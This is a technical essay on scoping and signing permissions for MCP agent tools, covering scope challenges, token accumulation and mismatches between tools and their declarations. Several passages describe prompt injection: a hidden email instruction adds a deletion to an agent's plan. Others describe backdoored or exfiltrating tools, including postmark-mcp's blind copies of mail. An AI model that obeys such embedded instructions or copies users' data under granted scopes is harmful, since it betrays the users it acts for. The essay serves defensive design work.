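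British banking has a working model for the signing part. Under Open Banking's *OpenBanking OpenID Dynamic Client Registration Specification*, a central directory signs "software statements", which describe the software that other companies use to read customers' accounts or start payments. The directory has authority because it governs who takes part in the scheme, but no comparable body governs agent tools. MCP has deprecated dynamic registration in favour of documents that clients publish at their own web addresses, but a mail service can still use software statements with its own clients.

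The other kind of description covers the resource server, which is the tool server in MCP. Every MCP server that uses OAuth must publish a metadata document under RFC 9728, and the document can list the scopes the server supports. A field called `signed_metadata` can hold a signed copy of this information, and the IETF says "the issuer is vouching" for it.

A signed list of supported scopes doesn't solve the problem, because it covers the whole server instead of a single tool and doesn't have to be complete. IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Protected Resource Metadata* (2024), a draft of the standard, lets a server leave out scopes that it supports. MCP clients also aren't supposed to assume that the scopes a server asks for will match the list. A server could publish a signed list of two reading scopes and still ask for `mail.send` during a call without breaking either specification.

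### Approval by a company's identity provider

MCP has an extension for companies that moves authorization decisions from employees to an administrator. *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (Carleton, 2026) announced in June that the extension was stable. Under ordinary MCP authorization, each employee connects to each server separately, and the security team has no central control over what they allow. With the extension, an administrator enables a server once, and the company's identity provider controls access to it based on group, role and other conditions.

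When an employee signs in, the client gets a signed grant from the identity provider. The client then exchanges this grant for an access token at the MCP server's authorization server. The employee never sees a consent page for the individual server. Okta was the first identity provider to support the extension, and Anthropic's Claude products and Visual Studio Code were among the first clients. Asana, Atlassian, Figma and several other companies added support to their servers.

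In the rule's notation, the administrator now decides A, and the identity provider checks part of U. The extension doesn't supply D, because the administrator approves a server rather than a signed definition of each tool. If the Meeting Summariser's new version lists `mail.send`, the procedure Carleton describes doesn't compare it with the old version. Employees also no longer see a consent page, where they might have noticed the extra scope.

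A company could add this comparison by storing the approved declaration with its identity provider and limiting each grant to D ∩ A. The MCP server's authorization server would still issue the final token, so the company would depend on it to apply that limit. If the tool's provider runs that authorization server, the company would gain a central record of its decisions but not independent control over the token.

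### How few scopes a task needs

A token that complies with the rule can still be too broad for the task. If the user only asks when Tuesday's meeting starts, the agent needs `calendar.read` but not `mail.read`. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that works out the smallest set of scopes for each task and asks the user to approve any that are missing.

MiniScope starts with each service's documentation, which lists the API methods, or individual operations, that each scope permits. If one scope permits every method that another does, the system treats the first as broader. A client needs this kind of table to compare overlapping scopes. The researchers found that scope names don't reliably show which scope is broader. In Outlook, for instance, `Mail.Read` sounds narrower than `Mail.ReadWrite`, but the methods they permit don't fit that pattern.

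The agent then submits a plan listing the calls it wants to make. Taking the narrowest scope for each call doesn't always give the best result, because a method may accept several scopes. Suppose one call needs either scope X, which permits 5 methods, or scope Z, which permits 8. Another call needs either Y, which permits 6 methods, or Z. Choosing the narrowest scope each time gives X and Y, with a total of 11, while Z alone covers both calls at a cost of 8. MiniScope therefore considers all the calls together:

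```text
minimise    Σ cost(v) · x(v)
so that     every call has at least one chosen scope that permits it
```

Here x(v) is 1 if the system chooses scope v and 0 if it doesn't, and cost(v) is the number of methods that v permits. If the user has already granted some scopes, the system keeps them and looks for the set of additional scopes with the lowest total cost(v).

MiniScope gives the agent a session token instead of the user's real credentials. A checker compares each call with the approved scopes and attaches the real credentials only if the call passes. Without this separation, an agent could submit a harmless plan to get the credentials and then use them for something else. The real credentials may still permit much more than the current task requires, so the limit on the agent's access depends on the checker.

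Zhu and colleagues tested the system on artificial requests for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Notion. It added 1–6% to the running time. They also gave language models the same plans and documentation and asked for the smallest sufficient set of scopes. Three commercial models found it in 70–83% of cases, and two open models in 20–34%. In tasks that spanned several applications, GPT-5's choices permitted an average of 12% more methods than necessary, while Qwen 3's permitted more than twice as many. These models date from 2025, so the results probably understate what current models can do.

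The researchers also compared the permissions that ChatGPT and Claude connectors requested with the actions the connectors offered. Six connectors requested more than they needed:

| Connector | Methods the requested scopes permitted | Methods under the smallest sufficient scopes |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Gmail | 50 | 32 |
| ChatGPT, Google Calendar | 12 | 5 |
| ChatGPT, Notion | 32 | 13 |
| ChatGPT, Dropbox | 44 | 25 |
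| Claude, Google Drive | 45 | 27 |
| Claude, Notion | 32 | 29 |

ChatGPT's Gmail and Calendar connectors, for example, offered only read features but requested permission to change and delete messages and events. Claude's Google Drive connector also requested an extra scope, but that one was optional. A signed declaration wouldn't have prevented these requests, because the extra permissions were already in the first list that users saw, but it would have given reviewers a fixed list to compare with the tool's stated purpose.

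MiniScope minimises permissions for the agent's plan, which may not match what the user asked for. In one of the paper's examples, an email contains a hidden instruction to delete the message after replying. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, and MiniScope correctly identifies that deletion requires full access to Gmail. The attack fails only because the user notices the permission request and refuses. The studies of permission prompts on phones and in agents suggest that many users would approve the request.

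A task may also have no single smallest set of permissions. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, examined the permission tables for Microsoft Graph, which covers Microsoft's cloud services, and for 517 Google APIs. A set of permissions is minimal if no set that allows only some of the same actions can complete the task. The study found that 29.8–33.3% of the Microsoft tasks and 3.2% of the Google tasks had two or more minimal sets, none contained in another.

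A program can read information about a project in BigQuery, Google's data analysis service, with either of two scopes. One permits 286 methods across 10 services, including some that change data. The other permits 565 methods across 27 services, all read-only. The better choice depends on whether the user is more worried about changes to data or exposure of it. Using its formula for comparing scopes, MiniScope would select the first because it permits fewer methods.

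Xu generated the tasks from the structure of the tables, so the percentages don't show how often real agents face this choice. When six recent models chose from lists of possible grants, they picked a minimal one in 99% of 1,708 decisions. But in 22.1% of decisions, another option was at least as good on all four of Xu's measures of risk. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant. A provider could similarly explain in its declaration why it chose one scope over another.

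MiniScope needs a plan before it can choose scopes. *Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching* (El Helou, Troiani et al., 2025) describes a system that uses the user's request instead. A trusted proxy between the user and the agent sends the original request to the authorization server. When the agent asks for scopes, a language model on the server judges whether each corresponding tool suits the user's request. The server issues a token with only the scopes that pass, so an agent can't gain access just by asking for more.

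The researchers tested this with GPT-4o on artificial tasks for 12 public MCP servers. Each test mixed tools that the task needed with tools that it didn't:

| Tools the task needed | Correct decisions | Needed tools that the model approved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 99% |
| 2 | 86% | 82% |
| 3 | 72% | 57% |

Errors compound when a task needs several tools. If the model approves each needed tool 57% of the time and its decisions are independent, it approves all the tools in only about 19% of three-tool tasks (0.57³), so about 81% lack at least one tool they need. El Helou and colleagues report a similar figure, a false negative rate of 0.78 for tasks that needed three tools. On a public dataset whose requests state each step more plainly, the model approved 86% of the needed tools in three-tool tasks.

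GPT-4o is now an old model, and a current one would probably make fewer mistakes. But a better model may not prevent abuse, because the matcher relies on tool descriptions that the provider writes. A dishonest provider could word a description to make an unnecessary tool look essential.

If the authorization server withholds a scope by mistake, the agent has to ask again or abandon the task. Matching is therefore more useful for narrowing a token within D ∩ A than for replacing the declaration. Later work makes this narrowing easier. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes CAPMAS, a system that combines task matching with Macaroons, which are tokens whose holders can add restrictions without going back to the issuer.

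Even if a token's scopes exactly match the declared ones, the token can't be narrower than the scopes the service offers. Summarizing Tuesday's budget meeting requires only a few messages, but `mail.read` may give access to the whole mailbox. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) explains that a scope covers a type of operation, not the particular data a task involves. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds that a scope such as `files.read` doesn't specify the purpose of the access, the permitted recipients, or an expiry at the end of the task.

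## How MCP servers ask for scopes during a call

In case 2, the Meeting Summariser's definition stays the same, but its server refuses a call until the client obtains `mail.send`. MCP allows such requests, and they can be legitimate. As the Agentic AI Foundation explains, an agent may work on a task for a long time and need more access as new information comes in. A client therefore needs a way to recognise requests that go beyond what the provider declared, rather than refusing every request for more scopes.

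### From no authorization to scope challenges

MCP's authorization rules have changed with every revision since the launch:

| Revision | State of authorization |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | No authorization rules |
| March 2025 | OAuth, with the tool server signing users in itself |
| June 2025 | The tool server only checks tokens, and a separate authorization server can issue them |
| November 2025 | A server can ask for more scopes during a call |
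| July 2026 | The client keeps track of the scopes it requested earlier |

In the March 2025 design of the Model Context Protocol, the client sent the user's browser to the tool server to log in, so a provider had to handle logins as well as tools. The November 2025 change list (Model Context Protocol, 2025) uses the term "incremental scope consent" for the new scope requests during a call.

Descope's *What the July 2026 MCP Revision Means for Identity* finds that the latest revision mostly changes how clients and servers communicate. The revision's authorization changes, listed in Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), include checks that stop a client from confusing one authorization server with another. None of these changes adds scopes to tool definitions, so a standard client first learns which scopes a particular tool needs when the server refuses a call to it.

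### A scope challenge, step by step

Suppose the user asks for notes on Tuesday's budget meeting, and the server now wants to send mail:

1. The client calls the Meeting Summariser with a token that carries `calendar.read` and `mail.read`.
2. The server refuses with the HTTP status 403 and a header that names the missing scope.
3. The client adds `mail.send` to the scopes it requested earlier, which makes three.
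4. The client opens the authorization server's page and requests all three. The user consents.
5. The client receives a new token and repeats the call.

The server's refusal in step 2 looks like this:

```http
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
  scope="mail.send",
  resource_metadata="https://tools.notes.example/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource",
  error_description="Mailing the notes needs permission to send mail"
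```

According to the Model Context Protocol, the server should name every scope the call needs in one challenge, so that the user doesn't face several consent pages in a row. The server may work out the list from the call's arguments. The client should retry the call only a few times before treating the refusal as permanent.

Host applications differ in how they handle this. Anthropic's *Lazy authentication for MCP servers* says that Claude asks the user to authorize again, then repeats the call automatically. A bug report on Cursor's forum, *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope*, describes a client that showed the error but gave the user no way to consent during the session.

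ChatGPT reads the challenge from a different place. Under OpenAI's *Authentication*, the server returns a tool result marked as an error and puts the challenge in its `_meta` field. Developers discussed the mismatch in the forum thread *Mixed Auth & Scope Escalation Dissonance with MCP Spec*. Claude treats a tool error as text for the model and shows no consent prompt, so a provider that wants to support both products may need to send the challenge in both forms.

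One technical advantage of OpenAI's version is that a challenge inside the result can also report a missing scope that the tool's code discovers partway through, for example when the mail service rejects a request. With a 403, the server has to decide before the code runs because, according to Anthropic, anything the code returns goes out as a normal HTTP response.

### What "authoritative" means

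The July 2026 text from Model Context Protocol tells clients to treat the scopes in a challenge as "authoritative for the current operation". This is slightly clearer than the wording in Model Context Protocol (2025), "authoritative for satisfying the current request". Soormally had asked in *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization* whether the 2025 wording meant the scopes the call needs or the complete set the client should request. The new text adds that the call requires these scopes and that the client should request them alongside earlier ones.

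Neither version requires the user to grant the scopes. But the client can't see the server's code, so it has to rely on the server's list of scopes for the call. If the server responds to a request for a plain summary with a challenge for `mail.send`, the client can't tell from the protocol that permission to read mail would have been enough.

Clients can't assume that the scopes in a challenge will match the server's published list of supported scopes. That list is meant to contain the minimum for basic functions, with further scopes requested later. A signed declaration instead states the most a tool may request.

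An intruder who takes over the tool server can put any scope in a challenge, but needs the provider's private key to add a scope to the signed declaration.

The authorization server still asks for consent, but its page may tell the user little. The OAuth client is the host application, so the page names the host, not the Meeting Summariser. In Anthropic's sample setup, the consent page has to display the client's web domain. A user who sees their usual desktop assistant requesting permission to send mail during a task they asked for will probably agree. The authorization server also has no declared limit to compare the request with, so it can't warn that `mail.send` is new for this tool.

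### How repeated challenges enlarge a token

Clients add new scopes to old ones because replacing them can cause an endless loop of authorization requests. Soormally found this problem while building an MCP server for WunderGraph, a company that makes software for connecting APIs. The server had one tool for reading employee records and another for updating them. The test client, an official example from MCP's TypeScript SDK, started with a token for `employees:read`. When it called the update tool, the server required `employees:write`, and the client requested only that scope. The new token didn't allow reading, so the next challenge required `employees:read`, and the client requested only that scope, losing `employees:write`. The browser kept opening for new authorizations as the cycle repeated.

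At the time, Model Context Protocol recommended that servers prevent this by repeating the user's existing scopes in each challenge. The server then had to know what the client's token already carried. Soormally argued that the client should keep track instead, and the July 2026 revision adopted this approach. If Q₀ is the set of scopes the client requests first, and R₁ to Rₙ are the sets in later challenges, the client's next request is:

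```text
Qₙ = Q₀ ∪ R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ … ∪ Rₙ
```

This set can grow but never shrink. Suppose the provider of the Meeting Summariser offers several functions on one server, and the user agrees to every request:

| What the user asks for | Scopes in the challenge | Scopes the token then carries |
|---|---|---|
| A summary | `calendar.read`, `mail.read` | 2 |
| Mail the notes to everyone | `mail.send` | 3 |
| Book a follow-up meeting | `calendar.write` | 4 |
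| Save the notes in a shared folder | `files.write` | 5 |
| Another summary | None | 5 |

The last summary needs two scopes, but the client sends a token with five. If one of the messages it reads contains hidden instructions, the agent could use the token to send mail, change the calendar and write files. Each consent was reasonable when the user gave it, but the user never had to decide whether the agent should hold all five scopes at once.

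A client may also request a scope again after the user has refused it. One passage of the July 2026 text tells clients to include scopes the user *granted* earlier, but the detailed procedure tells them to include scopes the client *requested* earlier. If a client follows the detailed procedure and its user refused `mail.send`, it will request `mail.send` again the next time the server asks for `calendar.write`. Clients should use the granted scopes, or at least remove the ones the user has refused.

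It is also unclear when a client should start again with fewer scopes. One natural time is when the token has expired and the user has to sign in from scratch. In *feat(server): OAuth scope challenge support (step-up auth)*, SamMorrowDrums (2026) asked in May for a rule so that software kits would all handle this the same way. The released revision contains no rule for dropping scopes.

Claude's tokens gain scopes more slowly. On each challenge, Claude combines the new scopes with those the server advertised at the start, but it doesn't reliably carry forward scopes from earlier challenges. In the table's example, the token could lose `mail.send` when Claude books the meeting, and the user would have to consent again before mailing more notes. Anthropic therefore advises servers to repeat the scopes a user still needs, as the older revision recommended. SamMorrowDrums, who develops GitHub's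 MCP server, said it would also keep repeating them at least until the code editor VS Code combines scopes itself. Support for these challenges is spreading, and in June koic (2026) worked on handling them in MCP's Ruby kit.

### Scope lists without signatures

Some providers already list scopes for each tool. OpenAI asks developers of ChatGPT plugins to add a field called `securitySchemes`. For the Meeting Summariser it would read:

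```json
"securitySchemes": [
  { "type": "oauth2", "scopes": ["calendar.read", "mail.read"] }
]
```

The other type, `noauth`, marks a tool that anyone can call without signing in. A tool may list both types, which lets ChatGPT start with anonymous calls and offer more once the user connects an account. OpenAI says the scope list is meant to make the consent screen accurate, and that the developer's server must still check the token and its scopes on every call.

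The field confused some developers because it was missing from the software kit that OpenAI's example used. A reply in the forum thread *Are ChatGPT docs lying about this MCP tool field existing?* explained that OpenAI had proposed it for MCP but the specification didn't include it. The July 2026 revision of the specification still doesn't include it.

`securitySchemes` supplies the list that case 2 lacks, but the provider doesn't sign it. ChatGPT requires both this metadata and a challenge before it shows the consent page for a particular tool, but OpenAI doesn't describe any check that the scopes in the challenge are on the tool's list. A server that declares two read scopes and then requests `mail.send` might get the same consent page as one that requests only the scopes it declared.

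Developers of MCP's TypeScript SDK have worked on a list of required scopes that stays on the server. In GitHub issue 1151, *Server SDK support for scope challenges on tool calls*, pcarleton described how developers had to read the raw request, match the tool's name, compare scopes and write the 403 response by hand. The requested features would let developers attach a list of required scopes to a tool and let a tool raise a challenge while running.

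SamMorrowDrums's pull request 1624 implements the first feature. The developer writes the scopes next to the tool's code, and the kit compares them with the token before the tool runs. A second list, `accepted`, handles broad scopes that include narrower ones, and a token passes if it has any scope on that list. SamMorrowDrums acknowledges that this check can go wrong when a tool needs two scopes. If the Meeting Summariser accepted `calendar.read`, `mail.read` or `mail.full`, a token with only `mail.full` would pass even though it can't read the calendar.

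These lists never reach the client, because the pull request leaves the tool definition unchanged. They help an honest provider send correct challenges, but the provider can edit them at any time without a client noticing. In late May 2026 the pull request was still open, and the original issue was labeled "needs decision".

### Scopes that depend on the arguments

A fixed list of scopes for each tool doesn't suit every service. On GitHub, anyone can read a public repository, but reading a private one requires a token with the broad scope `repo`. The same MCP tool may read both kinds, so the scope it needs depends on which repository the agent names in the call.

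SamMorrowDrums (2025) explained in *SEP-1862* that with one list of scopes per tool, GitHub's server had to ask for `repo` even if the user only wanted public projects. Otherwise, the server couldn't ask for that scope when the user needed a private project. SamMorrowDrums called the problem "currently not solvable".

The Tool Scopes Working Group took up the issue in February 2026. According to the notice for Model Context Protocol's *Tool Scopes Working Group Meeting*, GitHub handles challenges in a separate layer in front of the standard kit, so it parses each request twice, and some GitHub scopes don't correspond to single tools unless the server considers the arguments. The group, whose organisers came from GitHub, OpenAI, Asana and several identity companies, wanted standard ways to determine the required scopes and publish them to users.

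SEP-1862, GitHub pull request 1862 to the specification, would let a client send a tool's name and intended arguments before the real call. The server would return a tool definition adjusted to those arguments. For example, if a tool can both read and delete files, the server could mark a request to read a file as harmless. The proposal currently covers only annotations, but SamMorrowDrums suggests that it could later return scopes too. SEP-1862 had a sponsor and "draft" status in February 2026, and it is not among the changes in the July revision.

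If this method did return scopes, the provider couldn't use its offline key to sign a new answer for every call. A client could still compare the answer with a signed list of every scope the tool may request. The server would also learn the intended arguments before the user had confirmed the call, which could matter if they contain private text.

A more modest proposal appears in GitHub discussion 698, *Can tools/list surface scope requirements to reduce runtime 403s?* The opening post raised the concern that in companies with more than 100 tools, a client might discover its missing permissions only through repeated refusals. A reply suggested publishing the scopes each tool *typically* requires and letting the server make the final decision at the time of the call, based on the current token, the person or program acting, the data involved and the circumstances. This would help clients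 plan ahead, but "typically" sets no limit, so a server could still issue a challenge for `mail.send`.

The working group no longer operates separately. Model Context Protocol (MCP) listed it as active with its charter pending on 2 June 2026, but a later MCP charter moves all authorization work into one Authorization Interest Group and archives the separate channels. Whether and how servers should publish scopes for each tool is still on that group's agenda. Server identity and provenance belong to the groups working on the registry and server descriptions. A signed permission declaration would require agreement between these groups because it needs both the scopes for each tool and the server's identity and provenance.

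### Why tool annotations remain hints

MCP's maintainers have debated whether clients can rely on a server's descriptions of its own tools. When a contributor proposed annotations such as `readOnlyHint`, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use a flag that it can't trust. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers. Under the compromise in the specification, every annotation is a hint, and each client decides how much weight to give it, according to Model Context Protocol. A tool without annotations counts as potentially destructive.

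The maintainers now ask whether each new proposal is a hint or a contract. They say an annotation that is useful only when it is true belongs in the authorization system, the connection or the environment where the tool runs. For example, a client that relied on a false `readOnlyHint` might skip a confirmation prompt.

A list of scopes can be a hint that tells the client what to expect, or a limit that the client enforces. A limit works even if the provider is dishonest, because leaving `mail.send` off the list only prevents the tool from getting it. A dishonest provider could instead list scopes the tool doesn't need, but the user or administrator can see them before approving the tool.

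### Checking a challenge against the declaration

Case 2 can be resolved by combining the two mechanisms. The server may ask for scopes during a call, but the client accepts the challenge only if the tool's current signed declaration lists every scope in it (R ⊆ D). For anything else, the provider has to sign a new version. The client also checks whether the user has approved the scopes:

| Scopes in the challenge | What the client does |
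|---|---|
| All declared and approved (R ⊆ D ∩ A) | Requests a wider token |
| All declared, but some not approved | Asks the user about R \ A before requesting them |
| Some not declared | Refuses the challenge and fetches the tool's definition again |

Some servers still repeat the user's existing scopes in each challenge, as the November 2025 revision recommended. A challenge to the Meeting Summariser might include a scope the user granted for another tool on the same server. To avoid a false alarm, the client should ignore scopes already in the token when making the comparison.

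The specification allows this rule. A client acting for a user *should* try to obtain the missing scopes, but clients may also handle the error "in other, appropriate ways". Servers wouldn't need to change how they write challenges.

The Meeting Summariser's server returns a challenge with R = {`mail.send`}, while D = {`calendar.read`, `mail.read`}. Because `mail.send` is not in D, the client doesn't contact the authorization server, and the token doesn't change. The client then fetches the definition again, because its stored copy may be a few minutes old and an honest provider may already have published version 1.1.0. If a valid new version lists `mail.send`, case 2 becomes case 1, and the user sees a prompt that names both the tool and the added permission. Otherwise, the call fails.

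An intruder on the server can't get past this check without the provider's key. A dishonest provider can sign the new version, but it has to disclose the request before it gets the scope, and an administrator can compare the versions later. The provider can also refuse to produce any summaries until the user agrees. The client can keep the scope off the token, but it can't make the server produce them without the scope.

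The rule covers only the token that the client requests. The November 2025 revision also added URL mode elicitation, which lets a server request that the client open a web page for the user. The Meeting Summariser's server could use it to send the user to the mail service's consent page and obtain `mail.send` for its separate credential. The client would receive no scope challenge, so the mail service's authorization server would have to compare the request with the declaration.

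**The test on an argument-dependent scope.** For a GitHub tool that reads repositories, the result depends on how the provider declares `repo`:

| Declaration | Public repository | Private repository | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out `repo` | Works | Client refuses the challenge | Interrupted work |
| Lists `repo` | Works without `repo` on the token | Client can request `repo` | Over-declaration |
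| Splits the tool in two | First tool works without `repo` | Second tool declares `repo` | More tools, and the agent must choose correctly |

Listing `repo` is usually most practical. The client doesn't have to request the scope at the start, so someone who reads only public projects can keep a token without it. This partly solves the problem SamMorrowDrums described, if the server checks the arguments before it issues a challenge.

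But the declaration now covers more than many users need. The server could also ask for `repo` when the agent reads a public project, and the challenge would pass because R ⊆ D. The rule doesn't check whether the call needs that scope. Providers would also have a reason to declare every scope they might want, as Android developers did, because a missing scope would stop a customer's work.

Such an interruption could cause a long delay. An agent working overnight might reach a private repository, have its challenge refused, and wait until the provider signs a new version and an administrator approves it. It is hard to estimate how often this would happen because standard tool definitions don't list scopes to compare with real challenges.

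A declaration with two signed lists would reduce both problems. The first would list the scopes the tool always needs. The second would list the scopes it may request for certain arguments, each with a short reason such as "only for private repositories". The client would ask the user about the first list when they approve the tool, and about a scope on the second list only after the server requests it in a challenge. The client could then show the provider's reason next to the repository named in the call, so a user who had asked about a public project would have grounds to refuse.

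## When behaviour changes and the declaration does not

In case 3, a new program on the Meeting Summariser's server copies the user's mail to an outside address, while the server keeps sending clients the original definition. The definition's signature is still valid, its hash matches the one the client pinned, and the token carries only the two reading scopes. All the checks described so far pass because they examine only the definition or the token, and neither has changed.

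The signature shows who wrote the definition, but whether the definition is true depends on the tool's code, which the client doesn't see.

### Daily Wallpaper and postmark-mcp

ETDI fails on Daily Wallpaper, Bhatt and colleagues' own example. When the tool's new code starts uploading the user's documents, the client still finds the same version and hash, so it accepts the definition without asking the user.

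Uploading files requires internet access, which the user had approved. Reading the Documents folder goes beyond the declared permissions, but ETDI can't block it. A program doesn't need an access token to read files on the machine where it runs, so only the operating system can stop it.

At least part of Daily Wallpaper must run on the user's machine, because a remote server can't search someone's Documents folder or set their desktop picture. Bhatt and colleagues describe the change as one to "server-side logic", but the new code has to reach the user's machine as an update, unless the original program could already fetch and run instructions from elsewhere. The machine can check an update, so Daily Wallpaper is easier to defend against than the Meeting Summariser, whose code is entirely remote.

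A real attack in September 2025 used postmark-mcp, a package on npm, a public directory of JavaScript packages. The package let agents send email through Postmark, a service that companies use to send email from their software. Postmark says that an impostor published the package, built trust over 15 versions and added a backdoor in version 1.0.16. Postmark had not published an MCP server on npm before the incident.

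Koi, the security company that discovered the backdoor, reports that the attacker had copied the code from Postmark's public repository. Version 1.0.16 added a single line, which sent the attacker a blind copy of every email. According to Koi's timeline, nothing else changed.

The update changed no declared permissions, since standard MCP definitions don't declare any. A signed declaration would have listed permission to send mail in every version, because that was the tool's purpose, and a blind copy only adds a recipient. D, A, G and R would all have stayed the same.

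An ETDI client would still have asked the user to approve version 1.0.16 if the developer had raised the version number in the signed definition to match the package. The prompt would have shown the same permissions as before, and the earlier versions had all been harmless, so most users would probably have agreed. The developer could also have left the definition unchanged and updated only the package.

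Signatures could have helped against the impersonation. A client that accepted only Postmark's key for Postmark tools would have rejected every version of the package. However, Koi found that the publisher used a real name and had a GitHub profile full of legitimate projects. The publisher could have signed the tool under that name with a valid signature.

The number of people the attack affected is unclear. Koi estimated that about 300 organisations were sending 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day to the attacker, assuming that a fifth of the package's 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use. That estimate is probably too high, because ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* gives a total of about 1,643 downloads, barely more than one week's worth at Koi's rate. ThaiCERT dates the malicious release to 17 September. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025),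 an entry in a public vulnerability database, followed nine days later. The developer removed the package from npm, but this did not affect copies already installed.

The blind copies went out through Postmark, so victims could find them in their mail logs. The Meeting Summariser's new program leaves less evidence because it sends the messages over its own connection, and the mail service receives only ordinary read requests.

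### What a hash of the interface reveals

Bhatt and colleagues address hidden changes on the server by including a hash of the server's API contract in the signed definition. An API contract is a machine-readable description of the requests a server accepts and the responses it returns, often written in the OpenAPI format. If the provider changes the contract, the hash changes too, and the provider has to sign a new version for the user to approve.

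For the Meeting Summariser, this would reveal some changes and miss others:

| Change | Effect on the contract's hash |
|---|---|
| The server accepts a new `recipients` input | Changes |
| The server returns the full text of each message with the notes | Changes, if the contract lists the new field |
| The provider corrects a typo in the contract | Changes |
| The server keeps a permanent copy of each message | None |
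| The server sends each message to an outside address | None |

The contract describes what passes between the server and its callers. The new program in case 3 accepts the same meeting name and returns the same page of notes, so its contract is identical. The line added to postmark-mcp would also have escaped detection, because it didn't change how an agent called the tool.

The provider computes the contract hash when signing the tool's definition, and the hash stays the same even if the server later changes. To detect a change, a client would have to download the current contract regularly, hash it again and compare the two hashes. Even then, a dishonest provider could keep publishing the old contract while the server accepted requests that the contract doesn't mention. Contract hashes are therefore better at catching honest providers who change an interface and forget to update the tool's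 definition.

Bhatt and colleagues leave the automated comparison of a tool's behaviour with its declared permissions to future work.

### What an identity provider would have to observe

The project's documentation, *Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI)*, is more optimistic. Its diagram shows an identity provider reporting a scope violation, which the provider could do only by observing what the tool does.

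To do this for the Meeting Summariser, the identity provider would first need the mail service's record of every request made with the tool's credential. This record would reveal an attempt to send mail, but the mail service would reject it anyway. In case 3, the record shows the server reading calendar entries and messages, as it does for every summary. The extra requests might look suspicious if the new program also fetched mail unrelated to any meeting, but nothing in the record would change if it copied only the messages it needed for the notes.

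To detect the copying itself, the identity provider would have to read the server's outgoing traffic and distinguish the attacker's address from that of, for example, a company that stores data for the tool's provider. Only someone who controls the server can read this traffic, and in case 3 that is the dishonest provider or the intruder. The alert in the diagram would also be wrong, since the tool never exceeds its scopes.

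### Misused scopes, other credentials and tools that were never safe

Case 3 and postmark-mcp both involve the misuse of a scope that the user properly granted. A narrower scope reduces the damage, but any tool that can read a message can also copy it.

A tool may also use credentials unrelated to OAuth, such as a password in a file or an API key in its environment (the settings a program receives when it starts). *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that, according to its developer, only repeated a message, but that also returned a secret key from its environment. A signed declaration with an empty list of scopes would have been accurate for this tool, but the user could not have learned about the key from it.

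Other tools are already harmful when the provider first signs them. Shi and colleagues found one that was described as converting PDF files locally but uploaded them to an external service. Another was described as asking for the user's approval before placing an order on an exchange, but it placed the order without asking. Pinning doesn't help, because the client has stored the hash of a definition that was misleading from the start.

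Inspection before approval can also miss such tools. Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* that hidden code can stay inactive until it encounters a particular marker in a document.

### How often descriptions and code disagree

Shi and colleagues looked for mismatches between description and code in 19,200 tools from 2,214 MCP servers written in Python. Their program, DCIChecker, gives a language model each tool's description and the relevant code. It prompts the model twice for each pair, once to confirm that they agree and once to look for a mismatch, and uses a third prompt to settle any conflict between the two answers.

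DCIChecker found mismatches in 1,907 tools (9.93%), and 35% of the servers had at least one. The most common problem was a description that overstated what the code could do, which is more likely to waste the user's time than to leak data. Undeclared side effects, such as changing files or sending data elsewhere, made up 24.8% of the mismatches, or about 470 tools. Many of these may result from outdated documentation rather than malice.

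The researchers checked by hand 200 tools that DCIChecker had flagged and 200 that it had passed. They found that eight of the flagged tools were consistent and five of the passed tools were not. Since DCIChecker passed far more tools than it flagged, the true number of mismatches is probably somewhat higher than 1,907.

There is no comparable measurement of scope lists for MCP tools, but agent skills offer a rough parallel. A skill is a folder of instructions and scripts that an agent loads, and its author can list tools that the agent may then use without asking the user. Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Maliciousness*, examined 6,309 skills from two marketplaces. Only 770 had such a list:

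| Compared with what the skill could do, the list | Skills | Share of the 770 |
|---|---|---|
| Left something out | 457 | 59% |
| Included something unnecessary | 304 | 39% |
| Matched | 166 | 22% |

Some lists had both kinds of error, so the shares add up to more than 100%. The format also has no way to declare access to credentials, and the researchers found evidence of such access in 13% of all the skills.

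Android developers tended to make the opposite mistake and request too many permissions. Pandey and colleagues attribute the difference to enforcement, because an Android app can't use a permission it hasn't declared, while a skill can do things that its list omits. Providers would likewise have little reason to declare every scope if nobody enforced the declarations.

These figures come from a scanner that Metano Labs built. Three of the five researchers work there, and nobody outside the company has evaluated the scanner. *SkillScope* (2026), a separate study that used a different method, confirmed over-privileged actions in 6,590 of 68,312 skills, or about one in ten.

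Pandey and colleagues suggest that a marketplace or independent assessor could inspect each skill and sign its own account of what the skill can do. A similar arrangement for MCP tools would give users a second opinion alongside the provider's declaration. But the signature would apply only to the code the assessor inspected, so the client would still need to check that the tool was running that code.

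### Linking approval to the code

For a tool that runs on the user's machine, the client can pin the whole software package as well as the definition. Any new code then produces a different hash. Users who had pinned version 1.0.15 of postmark-mcp would have kept the harmless version until they chose to update.

The package must include all the code the tool runs, or at least fix the exact version of any code it leaves out. Many tools download other people's software when they are installed, and a change to that software can make a tool harmful without its author doing anything. Of the 2,871 skills in Pandey and colleagues' study that relied on such software, 99% failed to fix the exact version of at least one dependency.

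A signature on the package doesn't show that the code is safe either. Aun and colleagues cite the XZ backdoor, in which a widely used compression program carried hidden code in releases its maintainer had signed. Somebody has to read the published source, and that person needs to know that it produced the program users receive.

Reproducible builds provide this link. A build turns source code into a program, and it is reproducible if anyone who repeats it with the same source and settings gets an identical file. A reviewer can inspect the source, build the program and compare its hash with that of the provider's version. Users who can't do this can rely on hashes that reviewers publish.

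For a remote tool, the client also needs evidence of which program the server is running, which hardware attestation can provide. Some processors can run a program in an isolated area that even the machine's operator can't read or alter. The processor's firmware hashes the program's initial code and data, then signs the hash, called a "measurement", with a key built into the hardware. The client checks the signature and compares the measurement with one that reviewers have approved.

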